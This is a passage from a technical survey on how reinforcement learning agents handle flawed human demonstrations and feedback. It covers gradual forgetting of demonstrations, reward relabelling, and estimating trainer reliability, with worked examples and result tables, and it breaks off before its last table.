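| Episode | Forgetting rate | Human records | Agent's own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | about 26 | about 6 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 16 | 16 |
| 40 | 0.8 | about 6 | about 26 |
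| 50 and later | 1 | 0 | 32 |

This rule does not depend on how much the agent has learned, and neither does an annealing schedule that counts steps. Skrynnik and colleagues say the designer has to tune the speed for each task.

### The imitation loss

A demonstration shows what one action led to, but says nothing about the alternatives. Hester and colleagues explain that a network trained on demonstrations with Q-learning alone may give untried actions arbitrary high values and then spread these to earlier states. DQfD prevents this with an imitation loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

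imitation loss = max [Q(s, a) + margin] − Q(s, demonstrated action)

The maximum is over all actions, and the margin is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is 0 only when the demonstrated action's value is at least 0.8 higher than that of any other action. ForgER uses the same loss with a margin of 0.4.

The loss doesn't depend on whether the demonstrator chose well. Suppose a demonstrator always goes left in cell 3 of the corridor. The true values are 7.29 for left and 9 for right, so the loss is (9 + 0.8) − 7.29 = 2.51, and training pushes left up and right down. The ordinary Q-learning updates pull both estimates back towards their true values, and the human share determines which effect is stronger. The table assumes that the agent's own examples are half left and half right, that both losses have equal weight, and that the estimates in other cells are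 correct.

| Human share of the examples from cell 3 | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.60 | 6.80 | Left |
| 50% | 7.62 | 8.00 | Right |
| 10% | 7.38 | 8.89 | Right |
| 0% | 7.29 | 9.00 | Right |

The agent's choice changes when the human share falls below about 57%, which would happen in episode 22 under ForgER with d = 50. If the goal were worth 1 point instead of 10, the true values would be much closer together, and a human share of only 8.5% would keep the agent going left. A fixed human share of 10% would then preserve the mistake forever, while ForgER would preserve it only until episode 46.

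The imitation loss applies only to demonstrations, so it weakens as the share of human data falls and disappears when that share reaches zero. From then on, the network trains only on the results of the agent's own actions.

### Tests of ForgER

Skrynnik and colleagues tested low-quality demonstrations in *LunarLander*, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. The demonstrator was a trained agent, and they sorted its recorded attempts by score: 100 to 200, 0 to 100, and −100 to 0, where the craft broke. For each group, they compared DQfD with a constant demonstration share of one half against versions that dropped the demonstrations as soon as the agent began to act, or reduced their share to zero by episode 500 or 2,500. They ran each version ten times and report the results as learning curves.

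With the high-scoring and middle groups of demonstrations, gradual forgetting did better than DQfD or keeping a constant share of human data. With the high-scoring demonstrations, the agent improved substantially only after it stopped using them. Its performance dropped briefly as the human share became small, then rose well above the demonstrator's. Skrynnik and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations had held the agent to a policy that was good but not the best. Dropping them immediately did not work, because the agent needed their guidance early in training. With the worst demonstrations, the agent did better the sooner it dropped them.

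The best speed therefore depended on the quality of the demonstrations, which a designer may not know in advance. The demonstrations came from a program and differed in overall score, so they don't show what happens when a person is reliable in most states and consistently wrong in a few.

ForgER had mixed results against Policy Optimization with Demonstrations, a method that uses demonstrations to guide exploration without forcing the agent to copy them. On three small control tasks, the two methods did about equally well when the demonstrations were high-scoring, but ForgER did worse when they were low-scoring. ForgER did better on two tasks in which the demonstrator had scored well but used actions that the agent could not copy exactly.

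A correct demonstration can become wrong when the person's actions don't match those available to the agent. In the video game *Minecraft*, a person can turn the view by any angle, but the agent may have only a few fixed turns to choose from. The program has to replace each of the person's turns with one of these, and the new turn may miss the tree the person was aiming at.

To test the effect of mismatched actions, Skrynnik and colleagues used human demonstrations of chopping wood in *Minecraft*. They gave the agent either seven actions, which matched the human ones poorly, or ten, which matched them better. Each agent trained on the demonstrations for 150,000 updates and then played 250 episodes. One version reduced the share of human data to zero over the first 50 episodes, another kept it at a tenth throughout, and a third used DQfD's memory. The version that phased out human data did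 best with seven actions and no worse than the others with ten, where the difference was insignificant.

The falling share and the fixed tenth used almost the same amount of human data. A share that falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 50 episodes adds up to 25 episodes' worth of human batches, and so does a tenth over 250 episodes. If the episodes were about equally long, the advantage with seven actions came from using the data early, not from using less of it.

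Skrynnik and colleagues also report a score of 62 for ForgER and 49 for DQfD on the wood-chopping task, where an episode ends at 64 units of wood. ForgER's prediction errors were a little over half the size of DQfD's. Maps of which parts of the image affected each network's choices showed that ForgER relied on the trunks and crowns of trees, while DQfD also relied on blocks irrelevant to the task. Skrynnik and colleagues take this as a sign that DQfD had fitted the demonstrations too closely.

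Their most ambitious test was a *Minecraft* task in which the agent has to make a series of tools and finally mine a diamond. They compared two versions of ForgER with their own earlier system, the best entry in the MineRL competition. All three played 1,000 episodes each.

| Result | Competition entry | ForgER | ForgER with adjusted subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 57.7 | 74.1 | 104.3 |
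| Episodes with an iron pickaxe | 12 | 43 | 83 |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These scores are weak evidence about the effect of forgetting. ForgER also divided the task into subtasks automatically, used data from one subtask to train for others, and added random variation to camera movements. Skrynnik and colleagues did not run the same system with a fixed share of human data on this task, so the improvement could have come from any of these changes. The large gain from adjusting the subtasks by hand suggests that the division of the task mattered a lot.

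### Learning from bad demonstrations without copying them

If the imitation loss preserves a demonstrator's mistakes, a designer could remove the loss and still use the demonstrations. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* with Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), which learns from the reward recorded with each demonstrated action and has no separate term for copying the action.

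NAC solves the problem of untried actions by lowering their values when it raises the value of a demonstrated action that turned out well. Ordinary Q-learning would leave the other values unchanged. If the policy gives two actions a probability of 50% each, and Q-learning would raise the demonstrated action's value by 1, NAC raises it by 0.5 and lowers the other action's value by 0.5. If the demonstrated action turned out worse than expected, both changes reverse. The agent therefore follows the demonstrator only until a recorded reward counts against the demonstrated action.

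Gao and colleagues first tried this on a small grid with two paths to the goal, where the demonstrations showed only the longer one. After training on the demonstrations, both NAC and DQfD took the longer path. Once they could practise, NAC found the shorter path and DQfD did not. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and other steps earned nothing, so only the discount factor made the shorter path worth more. As in the corridor with a small reward at the goal, even a weak imitation loss may have outweighed that difference.

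Gao and colleagues then used *Torcs*, a driving game. A trained agent drove the car, but during the drive a program replaced a set percentage of its actions with the one the agent rated worst, so each bad action also affected the situations that followed. With 30% bad actions, NAC did better than DQfD and much better than plain imitation. They also tested 50% and 80% bad actions and report similar results, again as learning curves. At 80%, an agent that copied the most common action would usually copy the worst one, so NAC must have been learning from the rewards.

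Three non-expert players also drove for three hours each. DQfD led at first with their demonstrations, but NAC soon overtook it. This supports the idea that the imitation loss helps early and hurts later, although three players are too few to show how the result varies between people.

NAC doesn't filter out bad demonstrations or gradually reduce them, but it stops using human data more abruptly than ForgER does. In Gao and colleagues' published procedure, the agent trains on demonstrations only before it starts to act, then draws every batch from its own experience. Stopping abruptly worked for NAC but failed for ForgER in *LunarLander*, possibly because NAC uses the same objective before and after the switch, while removing an imitation loss suddenly changes the agent's objective.

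Skrynnik and colleagues compared the two methods in *Torcs*, and ForgER scored about 20% higher. But the demonstrations came from a well-trained agent, so the test doesn't show which method handles mistakes better.

NAC's tolerance of bad actions depends on the recorded rewards being correct. If a trainer had watched the drives and rewarded the bad actions, NAC would have learned to prefer them.

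### Old reward signals

A stored human reward can become misleading even if it was right when the trainer gave it. The trainer's standards may have changed, or the agent may have improved so much that the reward no longer applies.

TAMER corrects its reward model slightly after each signal, which gives recent signals more weight. In the grid experiments, Knox and Stone used a step size of 0.2. In the simplest case, where the model keeps a separate prediction for each step, every new signal about a step cuts the influence of earlier ones by 20%. An old signal keeps about 11% of its influence after ten new ones and about 1% after 20.

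Letting old signals fade as new ones arrive removes a one-off mistake if the trainer later gives correct signals about the same step. It doesn't remove a mistake that the trainer repeats, because the recent signals contain it too. The old signals also stop fading when the trainer leaves, and if the trainer judged a step only once, that judgement remains unless signals about similar steps change it.

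COACH has a different problem with old signals, because it treats feedback as a comment on the agent's current behaviour. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, built a version with a neural network, Deep COACH, that stores feedback and uses it repeatedly. Each record contains up to ten steps and ends with the trainer's signal. It also contains the probability the policy gave to each action at the time. When the program uses the record again, it multiplies each step's contribution by

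probability of the action now / probability of the action then

If the agent took an action with probability 0.5 when the trainer praised it and would now take it with probability 0.05, the multiplier is 0.1. Feedback on behaviour the agent has largely given up therefore loses most of its effect.

This ratio corrects for changes in the agent's behaviour, but not for changes in what the trainer would say. In the virtual dog experiment, people whose dog had been bad praised the same detour that others punished. If a program stored the early praise, the ratio could make it count for more or less, but could never turn it into punishment. An agent that had come to prefer the detour would keep receiving the old praise for it.

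The method also departs from its theory. The ratio assumes that the agent picks actions at random according to their probabilities, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable action so that trainers can follow what it is doing. Arumugam and colleagues added a term that keeps the actions' probabilities close together, so that new feedback can change the agent's behaviour quickly. They set no limit on the memory's size, so old feedback never left it.

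Deep COACH learned two tasks in a *Minecraft* room, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge, in 10 to 15 minutes each and with fewer than 100 feedback signals. Late in the patrol task, a few updates from the memory sometimes made the agent wander across the middle of the room. It usually recovered after a few more batches. In some trials with Deep TAMER, which also reuses stored feedback, similar lapses were permanent. The only trainers were two of the researchers. The researchers also did not test a version that removed old feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much outdated feedback contributed to these lapses.

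A program with a reward model can replace old rewards instead of dropping them. In *PEBBLE* (2021), Lee, Smith and Abbeel fit a reward model to comparisons between short clips of behaviour and use it to reward every step in the agent's memory. Whenever new comparisons change the model, the program recalculates the reward for every stored step. Otherwise the agent would learn from a mixture of rewards from different versions of the model. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a memory that stores no rewards, so there are none to correct when the model changes.

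Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and the agent kept all its experience of how the robot moved. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so the only errors came from the reward model, which was still learning.

Relabelling would not remove a person's mistake, because the human comparisons stay in a separate dataset that the program reuses each time it trains the reward model. If a person wrongly preferred a clip in which the robot dragged one leg, every new version of the model would learn from that choice. To remove its effect on the stored rewards, the designer would have to delete the comparison, retrain the reward model and then relabel the memory.

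### Forgetting is not unlearning

Deleting a record from the memory prevents the agent from learning from it again, but doesn't undo what the agent has learned. If the designer deletes the record of the wrong punishment in cell 3 of the corridor, the estimate for a step to the right stays at −0.5. The agent therefore still turns back there, and no new record of a step to the right enters the memory until the agent takes one at random.

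Further training can correct a mistake if the agent keeps encountering it and the environment reward contradicts it. An inflated value usually meets both conditions, but a wrongly punished action may meet neither. Deleting human data can even remove the only examples of an action that the agent has learned to avoid. The agent's own records stay in memory after the deletion, and they may be one-sided too because the agent collected them while following the trainer's guidance.

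In a neural network, the same weights determine the values of many states, so later training on other states may correct a mistake by chance or spread it. Early lessons can be especially persistent. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) found that agents tend to rely too heavily on their first experiences and ignore useful later evidence. Periodically resetting part of the agent improved its performance on Atari games and simulated control tasks.

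Their agents learned from their own experience, not from people, but the result matters for methods such as DQfD and ForgER, which begin with thousands of updates on human data alone. If those updates have the same lasting effect, gradually reducing the share of human data won't be enough to remove it. Resetting the network might help if the designer has already deleted the human data from the memory. Otherwise the network would relearn the same mistakes.

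Machine unlearning is stricter and aims to make a network behave as if it had never trained on certain data. The most reliable method is to delete the data and retrain the network from scratch. ForgER instead aims to keep the skills the agent gained from demonstrations while letting later experience correct the faults, so unlearning the demonstrations completely would defeat its purpose.

"Forgetting" can also mean an unwanted loss. Arumugam and colleagues describe the lapses in their patrol task as catastrophic forgetting, in which new updates to a neural network erase something it had learned correctly. Removing human data increases this risk because the network no longer trains on examples that might have preserved the skill.

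### When the human data was right

ForgER removes correct and incorrect demonstrations at the same rate, so it could discard data the agent still needs. Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, with between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded human steps for each. In the hardest games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, DQfD sampled human data more and more often as training went on. The agent was reaching new screens, where it had little experience of its own and the demonstrations became useful for the first time. A schedule that had already reduced the human share to zero would have removed them just before the agent needed them.

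Hester and colleagues conclude that the agent has to keep using the demonstrations. They cite a method that adds human data to the memory only at the start and doesn't keep it permanently. It did worse than DQfD on both games compared. But that method also lacked DQfD's training on demonstrations before play and its imitation loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the data.

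Keeping demonstrations in memory permanently also did not always limit the agent's performance. DQfD beat the best human attempt in 14 of the 42 games. In *Road Runner*, where successful agents exploit the scoring in a way that people don't, DQfD eventually matched an agent that had never seen a demonstration. The harm probably depends on how clearly the environment reward favours better behaviour than the person's.

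The game of Go provides an extreme comparison. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict expert moves from 30 million examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that this network was the starting point for reinforcement learning, in which the program improved by playing against itself. Self-play could correct the experts' mistakes, but it started from their style of play. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games and started with random moves. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

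This shows that human data can become unnecessary, but not that it had limited AlphaGo, because DeepMind also changed the network and how the program searched for moves. Go is also unusually suitable for learning without people. The rules give a correct reward at the end of every game, a computer can play millions of games, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. An agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* has a correct reward too, but may never reach it by random play. And if people's judgements are the only reward, an agent can't learn without human data.

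## Estimating where the trainer can be trusted

Annealing and forgetting treat all of a trainer's feedback alike. Suppose a trainer in the five-cell corridor is always right in cells 1, 2 and 4 and always wrong in cell 3. A schedule that lowers the trainer's weight fast enough to help the agent in cell 3 also discards good advice in the other cells, perhaps before the agent has learned from it. If the agent also receives environment reward, it can instead estimate how much to trust the trainer and weight the feedback accordingly.

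### One number for the trainer

In Advise, the algorithm Griffith and colleagues built for policy shaping, the trainer labels the agent's actions "right" or "wrong". The algorithm needs one number about the trainer, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label is correct. If D is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state, the probability that this action is the best one is

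C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

With C = 0.8 and D = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. Each further "right" label multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than chance, and the formula gives 0.5 whatever the trainer says.

The agent also estimates from its own experience how likely each action is to be the best. Griffith and colleagues did this with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. For each action, the agent then multiplies the probability from experience by the probability from the labels, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If stepping to the right in cell 3 has a 30% probability of being best based on experience and 94% based on the labels, the combined probability is 87%. Advise needs no schedule, because the agent's own probabilities move towards 0 or 1 as it gains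 experience and eventually outweigh any fixed number of labels.

For this formula, Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer and that random noise sometimes flips a label. Suppose instead that the trainer misunderstands cell 3 and is wrong there 80% of the time. Ten labels for a correct step would then typically include eight "wrong" and two "right", so D is −6. With C = 0.8, the formula gives the correct step a probability of 0.0002. To outweigh these labels, the agent would have to be more than 99.98% sure of the correct step from its own experience. Ten more labels in the same proportion would raise the odds against the correct step from about 4,000 to 1 to about 17 million to 1.

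A more accurate trainer can do more harm in this situation, because a single accuracy figure gives labels based on the trainer's one misconception the same weight as labels based on what the trainer knows. If the trainer is right 95% of the time overall, each label multiplies or divides the odds by 19, and the first ten labels alone put the odds at 47 million to 1 against the correct action.

### How Advise did in tests

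Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on a 5-by-5 *Pac-Man* with two food pellets and one ghost, and on a 4-by-4 *Frogger* with two cars and two water hazards. A person first marked the best action in every state, and a program then used these marks to give feedback with a set frequency and consistency. The results below are total rewards over 300 episodes, compared with Bayesian Q-learning alone and expressed as a share of the highest possible total. A score of 0 means the feedback made no difference, and a negative score means it lowered the total reward.

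| Feedback | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, always correct | *Pac-Man* | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| | *Frogger* | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Half of steps, 80% correct | *Pac-Man* | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| | *Frogger* | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Every step, 55% correct | *Pac-Man* | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
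| | *Frogger* | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 | 0.02 |
| A tenth of steps, always correct | *Pac-Man* | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| | *Frogger* | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

(The published table seems to have swapped the settings of the last two kinds of feedback. The rows here follow the accompanying text.)

Advise did best in six of the eight comparisons. In *Pac-Man* with 80% correct feedback, both action biasing and reward shaping beat it. Griffith and colleagues think action biasing gave the agent an extra push towards the goal because it tends to follow feedback too strongly. In *Frogger* with 55% correct feedback, action biasing was slightly ahead, but by less than the variation between runs. Advise's clearest advantage is that nearly worthless feedback did it almost no harm, while in *Pac-Man* such feedback made all three other methods perform worse than an agent with no trainer.

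The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because Advise received the true consistency, while the researchers tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and then kept those settings. They also tested Advise with wrong estimates of C. With a true consistency of 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made Advise ignore most of the feedback, so it did little better than it would with no trainer. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these two games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare.

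The other three methods reduce the influence of feedback over time on a schedule. With the settings from the small game, feedback had almost no effect in a larger *Frogger* with four cars and 33,360 states, where learning takes much longer. Advise still helped without new settings because C describes the trainer, not the size of the task.

### Estimating the number, for one trainer or several

Nobody tells an agent the consistency of a real person. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise to estimate it during training. If P is the current probability that an action is the best one, the estimate from the labels for that action is

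C = [P × "right" labels + (1 − P) × "wrong" labels] / all labels

For the trainer who labeled a right step in cell 3 "right" twice and "wrong" eight times, the estimate is (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8) / 10 = 0.26 if P is 0.9. The program alternates between updating C and P, which depends on both the labels and the agent's own experience. It then averages the estimates over the states the agent visits to get one number for the trainer.

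The environment reward makes this estimate possible. The program starts with C = 0.5, and if the agent has no experience that distinguishes two actions, P is 0.5 for both. The formula then returns C = 0.5 for any set of labels, so the program can't distinguish an excellent trainer from one who reverses every answer.

A trainer who is usually wrong becomes useful once the agent can tell reliable trainers from unreliable ones. If a trainer's consistency, C, is 0.2, a "wrong" label multiplies the odds in favour of the action by 4, just as a "right" label does when C is 0.8. Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers for the small *Pac-Man* game, with consistencies spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.9, each giving feedback on a fifth of the steps. The estimates for all eight approached the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer.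 In tests with single trainers, consistencies of 0.2 and 0.8 gave very similar results.

To combine several trainers, Yamagata and colleagues multiply their probabilities, which is correct if the trainers' mistakes are independent. Suppose three trainers with C = 0.8 each label the right step in cell 3 "wrong". The odds against that step become 4³ = 64 to 1. This is reasonable for independent mistakes, because three trainers would rarely all mislabel the same step, but if they all misread the same instruction, the program counts one mistake three times.

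The estimate is still an average over all states, so it doesn't solve the problem of a trainer who is wrong only in cell 3. As a next step, Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating consistency separately for groups of states.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, refined the estimate and let the agent choose what to ask about. After each episode, the program requests labels for the steps where it is least sure whether the agent's action was the best. They tested this with four simulated trainers whose consistencies were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. One task was to control the blood glucose of virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. For the adult patient, glucose stayed in the healthy range 60.6% of the time during training without feedback, 80.4% with feedback on randomly chosen steps, and 88.6% with feedback on the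 uncertain ones. In a taxi task with many good routes, choosing the questions made hardly any difference.

Erskine and colleagues got better results with a known consistency than with an estimated one. Asking about uncertain steps probably makes the agent more vulnerable to misconceptions, because a wrong label has the most influence where the agent's own experience provides the least information. The simulated trainers had no such misconceptions, because their errors were equally likely in every state.

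In simpler tasks, where the result of each decision doesn't depend on later steps, the agent can check advice straight away. Love, Ajoodha and Rosman developed CLUE (Cautiously Learning with Unreliable Experts) for such tasks. *Learning who to trust* reports that CLUE learned faster than an unassisted agent when the experts were reliable and coped with incorrect advice when they weren't. In the corridor, by contrast, the reward for good advice in cell 1 arrives three steps later. Guo handles a sparse-reward task by combining yes-or-no feedback from several imperfect advisers into a reward for the agent, which a separate review step can correct.

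### When reliability changes

A trainer makes more mistakes when tired and may make fewer after watching the agent for an hour. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, treat the adviser's reliability as a hidden quantity that can change at any step. Their agent considers five possible levels of reliability λ (lambda): 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. For each level, the probability that the adviser suggests an action is proportional to e^(λ × the action's value).

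If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 0 suggests each a third of the time. With λ = 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to these two values of λ and the adviser suggests the worst action. The probability that the adviser is choosing at random then rises from 50% to 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.09) = 79%. The agent also assumes a small chance at each step that the adviser's λ has changed, so its estimate gradually becomes less certain when no suggestions arrive.

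One of the test tasks was a pursuit game called *Tag*, in which the agent can't always see its target, so a suggestion can give it new information.

| Agent in *Tag* | Poor adviser (λ = 1) | Better adviser (λ = 2) | Good adviser (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores suggestions | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Follows every suggestion | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Estimates reliability | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |

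Even the poor adviser helped the agent that estimated reliability, but an agent that followed the same adviser blindly did worse than one that ignored it. Allowing for changes in the adviser's reliability barely reduced performance when that reliability was constant.

But this agent plans rather than learns. Asmar and Kochenderfer first solve the task without the adviser, then use the resulting action values to judge the suggestions. A learning agent has only rough action values at the start, when it most needs advice. Also, the lowest level of λ is 0, which represents an adviser who guesses, so the agent cannot represent a person who consistently recommends the wrong action.

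### Trust for each state and action

A trainer who doesn't know a robot arm's joint limits is wrong in particular places. REPaIR, the algorithm Kessler Faulkner and colleagues designed for such cases, keeps a separate trust value for each combination of state, action and feedback. At the end of every episode, it looks at the total environment reward and records the highest total so far for each combination that occurred in the episode. For positive feedback, the trust is

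trust = (highest total for this combination − lowest of these totals) / (highest of these totals − lowest of these totals)

where "these totals" are the records for all combinations. For negative feedback, the trust is 1 minus this number. Praise earns trust if the agent has gone on to do well after the action, and punishment earns trust if it never has.

The program keeps the feedback if its trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if its trust is at or below a lower threshold, and drops it in between. The thresholds depend on the learning method that receives the filtered feedback:

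| Learning method | Reverse at or below | Keep at or above |
|---|---|---|
| Control sharing | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Action biasing | 0 | 0.95 |
| Advise | 0.05 | 0.35 |

In the main experiment, a simulated agent must put four objects into one bin and two into another, then end the task. It gets +100 for ending correctly, −10 for ending wrongly and −1 for every other action, so a perfect episode earns 94. Suppose the recorded totals range from −110 to 94, and the trainer wrongly punishes the agent for putting the first object into a bin. Once the agent has taken that action in a perfect episode, the trust in the punishment is 1 − 1 = 0, and the program turns the punishment into praise.

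The rule works less well for small mistakes. If the agent puts a fifth object into the first bin, takes it out again and then finishes correctly, it earns 92. A trainer who rightly punished the fifth object gets a trust of 1 − (92 + 110) / (94 + 110) = 0.01. The program would then reverse this correct punishment if it used Advise or control sharing, and drop the punishment if it used action biasing. The highest total shows that an action wasn't a disaster, but the action may still have wasted time.

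### How strong the evidence for REPaIR is

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues randomly chose a share of the states and made the simulated trainer's feedback correct there and wrong everywhere else. This is a good test of systematic error. They ran each learning method without REPaIR at ten fixed levels of trust in the trainer, then compared these ten versions with the same method using REPaIR at a trust level of 0.8. The table shows how many of the ten did significantly worse than the version with REPaIR, and how many did significantly better.

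| States with correct feedback | Control sharing: beaten / better | Action biasing: beaten / better | Advise: beaten / better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

The researchers report that REPaIR matched or improved performance in 83% of the feedback settings for control sharing and action biasing, and in 100% for Advise. Each percentage is out of six settings, and a setting counts as a success if REPaIR did at least as well as most of the ten versions, even if it beat none of them. For example, control sharing with 80% correct feedback counts as a success, although REPaIR beat no version and lost to four.

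REPaIR helps most when the trainer is wrong in more than half of the states. With perfect feedback, it usually made control sharing and action biasing worse. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues explain that an agent that fully trusts the trainer can take full advantage of correct feedback. Another reason may be that REPaIR reversed correct punishments. When few states had correct feedback, agents with REPaIR did not significantly outperform plain Q-learning, which ignores the trainer.

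The experiment also provides little evidence on whether REPaIR is better than annealing. The researchers annealed the weights in control sharing and action biasing by only 0.01% after each episode. Over 100 episodes this leaves 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 99%, of the starting weight. Knox and Stone's multiplier of 0.98 would have left 13%. The baselines therefore had almost constant weights, and annealing the trainer's weight properly might have led to much less damage in the rows with bad feedback.

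In a test on a real robot arm, the feedback came from a camera system instead of a person. The arm had to find and grasp a cup, and the camera's view of the cup was completely blocked in a quarter of the positions. Over five runs, Advise with REPaIR averaged a score of 1,788, compared with 1,680 for Advise with a trust of 0.8 and 1,027 with a trust of 0.2. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

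### Consistency, results and hesitation

REPaIR can evaluate feedback only after an episode's outcome is known. *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, by Scherf, Turan and Koert, added signs that are available sooner. Its algorithm, LUNAA, handles advice about which action to take next and calculates three indicators between 0 and 1 for each state.

Consistency measures how often the person has given the same advice in this state, out of the last ten times. If they gave it nine times, the indicator is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. If they gave it five times or fewer, it is 0. Retrospective optimality applies REPaIR's formula for positive feedback to advice. The third indicator, based on the person's behaviour, falls if they take a long time to answer or their face moves a lot.

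The agent's trust in a piece of advice is the lowest of the three indicators, so one low indicator is enough to make the agent doubt the advice. If the trust is 0.3, the agent rejects the advice at least 70% of the time. As a fallback, LUNAA also uses a schedule that raises the agent's confidence in its own policy with every episode, so the agent eventually overrides the advice even if no indicator has found anything wrong.

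Scherf and colleagues first tried LUNAA in a grid world with 20 cells, a goal worth 100 points and fires worth −100. A simulated adviser gave correct advice for 20 episodes in every cell but one. In that cell, it either picked a wrong action at random each time or always recommended going up.

When the wrong advice was random, an agent using consistency and retrospective optimality learned significantly faster than one that relied on the schedule alone, and faster than one with no adviser. When the wrong advice was the same every time, the two indicators gave no significant advantage over the schedule (p = 0.605), and both agents learned more slowly than one with no adviser. A person who repeats a mistake gets a perfect score for consistency. Retrospective optimality can't detect the mistake until the agent has tried a better action, which it rarely does while it keeps following the advice.

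Adding the behavioural indicator made LUNAA the fastest of all, but the researchers had simulated the hesitation too. The adviser seemed unsure 95% of the time when it was wrong and sure 95% of the time when it was right. When the researchers made half of the wrong advice look confident, the agent again learned more slowly than with no adviser. Making half of the correct advice look hesitant did less damage, and LUNAA still learned faster than an agent on its own.

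### What 28 people did

Hesitation therefore helps only if people hesitate when they are wrong. Scherf and colleagues asked 28 people, most with little experience of robots, to advise a robot sorting objects into boxes. The right box depended on the object's weight, which only the robot could measure.

In the first experiment, the objects and the box labels were blue or orange, which led many people to sort by colour. They gave good advice about moving to an object and grasping it, but much worse advice about which box to use. The researchers replayed this advice to a learning agent for eight episodes. The agent learned significantly faster with consistency and retrospective optimality than with the schedule alone.

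This seems to contradict the grid-world result, since sorting by colour is a systematic error. The likely explanation is that the robot's description of a state included the object's weight but not its colour. A person who sends blue objects to one box and orange ones to the other will recommend different boxes for a blue and an orange object of the same weight, so a consistent misconception appears in the robot's data as inconsistent advice. If the robot had recorded colours, the consistency indicator would probably have missed the mistake.

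The response times show when hesitation is a useful sign and when it isn't.

| Situation | Median time for advice about boxes | Median time for other advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by colour, never told the result | 1.60 s | 1.81 s |
| Sorting by weight, familiar objects | 1.17 s | 1.27 s |
| Sorting by weight, unfamiliar objects | 2.56 s | 1.27 s |

People took about twice as long over unfamiliar objects, whose weight they had to guess. But people who had wrongly settled on colour and had not been corrected answered questions about boxes slightly faster than other questions. Slow answers show that a person is unsure, so they don't help detect misconceptions that people hold firmly. When participants learned the result after each episode, they became slower at choosing boxes, presumably because they had begun to doubt their rule.

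Facial movement was a weaker sign. The researchers left out seven participants with beards because the software couldn't track their faces properly. The other participants' faces moved slightly more when they sorted unfamiliar objects, but the indicator still rated most of their advice as confident. Scherf and colleagues call this part of the study a pilot analysis. They measured how behavioural signs affected learning speed only in the grid world.

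### Asking people how sure they are

A designer can let people state their doubt instead of reading it from their faces. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this with subjective logic, a form of probability that treats a lack of evidence separately from belief. An opinion about an action consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a starting probability a. The resulting probability is b + a × u, so a completely uncertain opinion leaves the starting probability unchanged.

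*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) applies the method to a vehicle that has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The adviser rates cells from −2 to +2 before training begins. The program turns each rating into an opinion and merges it with the agent's probabilities for the moves that lead to that cell. Suppose the agent initially gives each of four moves a 25% probability, and the adviser rates a neighbouring cell +2. The probability of moving there rises to 57% with u = 0, 35% with u = 0.5, and 28% with u = 0.8.

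A rating of −2 with no uncertainty reduces the probability of the move to 0. If the rating is wrong, the agent can't discover the error because it never makes the move. Even a little stated uncertainty lets the agent still make the move sometimes. With u = 0.2, the probability is about 8%.

Dagenais and David used a lake of 144 cells, a fifth of them holes, and gave 1 point for each successful crossing in 10,000 episodes. The table shows the average number of successes. An agent without advice averaged 698.

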